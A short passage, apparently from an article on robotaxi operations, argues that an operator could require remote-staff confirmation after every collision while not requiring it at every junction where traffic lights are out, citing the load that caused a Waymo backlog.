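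That default is not always right, since a car that has stopped on a railway crossing may need to move immediately. It also relies on remote staff, as did the confirmations that caused Waymo's backlog. But collisions are rare and usually happen one at a time, so a team that cannot answer 60 questions a minute about dark traffic lights may still be able to handle one collision a week. An operator could therefore require confirmation after every collision without requiring it at every junction where the lights are out.
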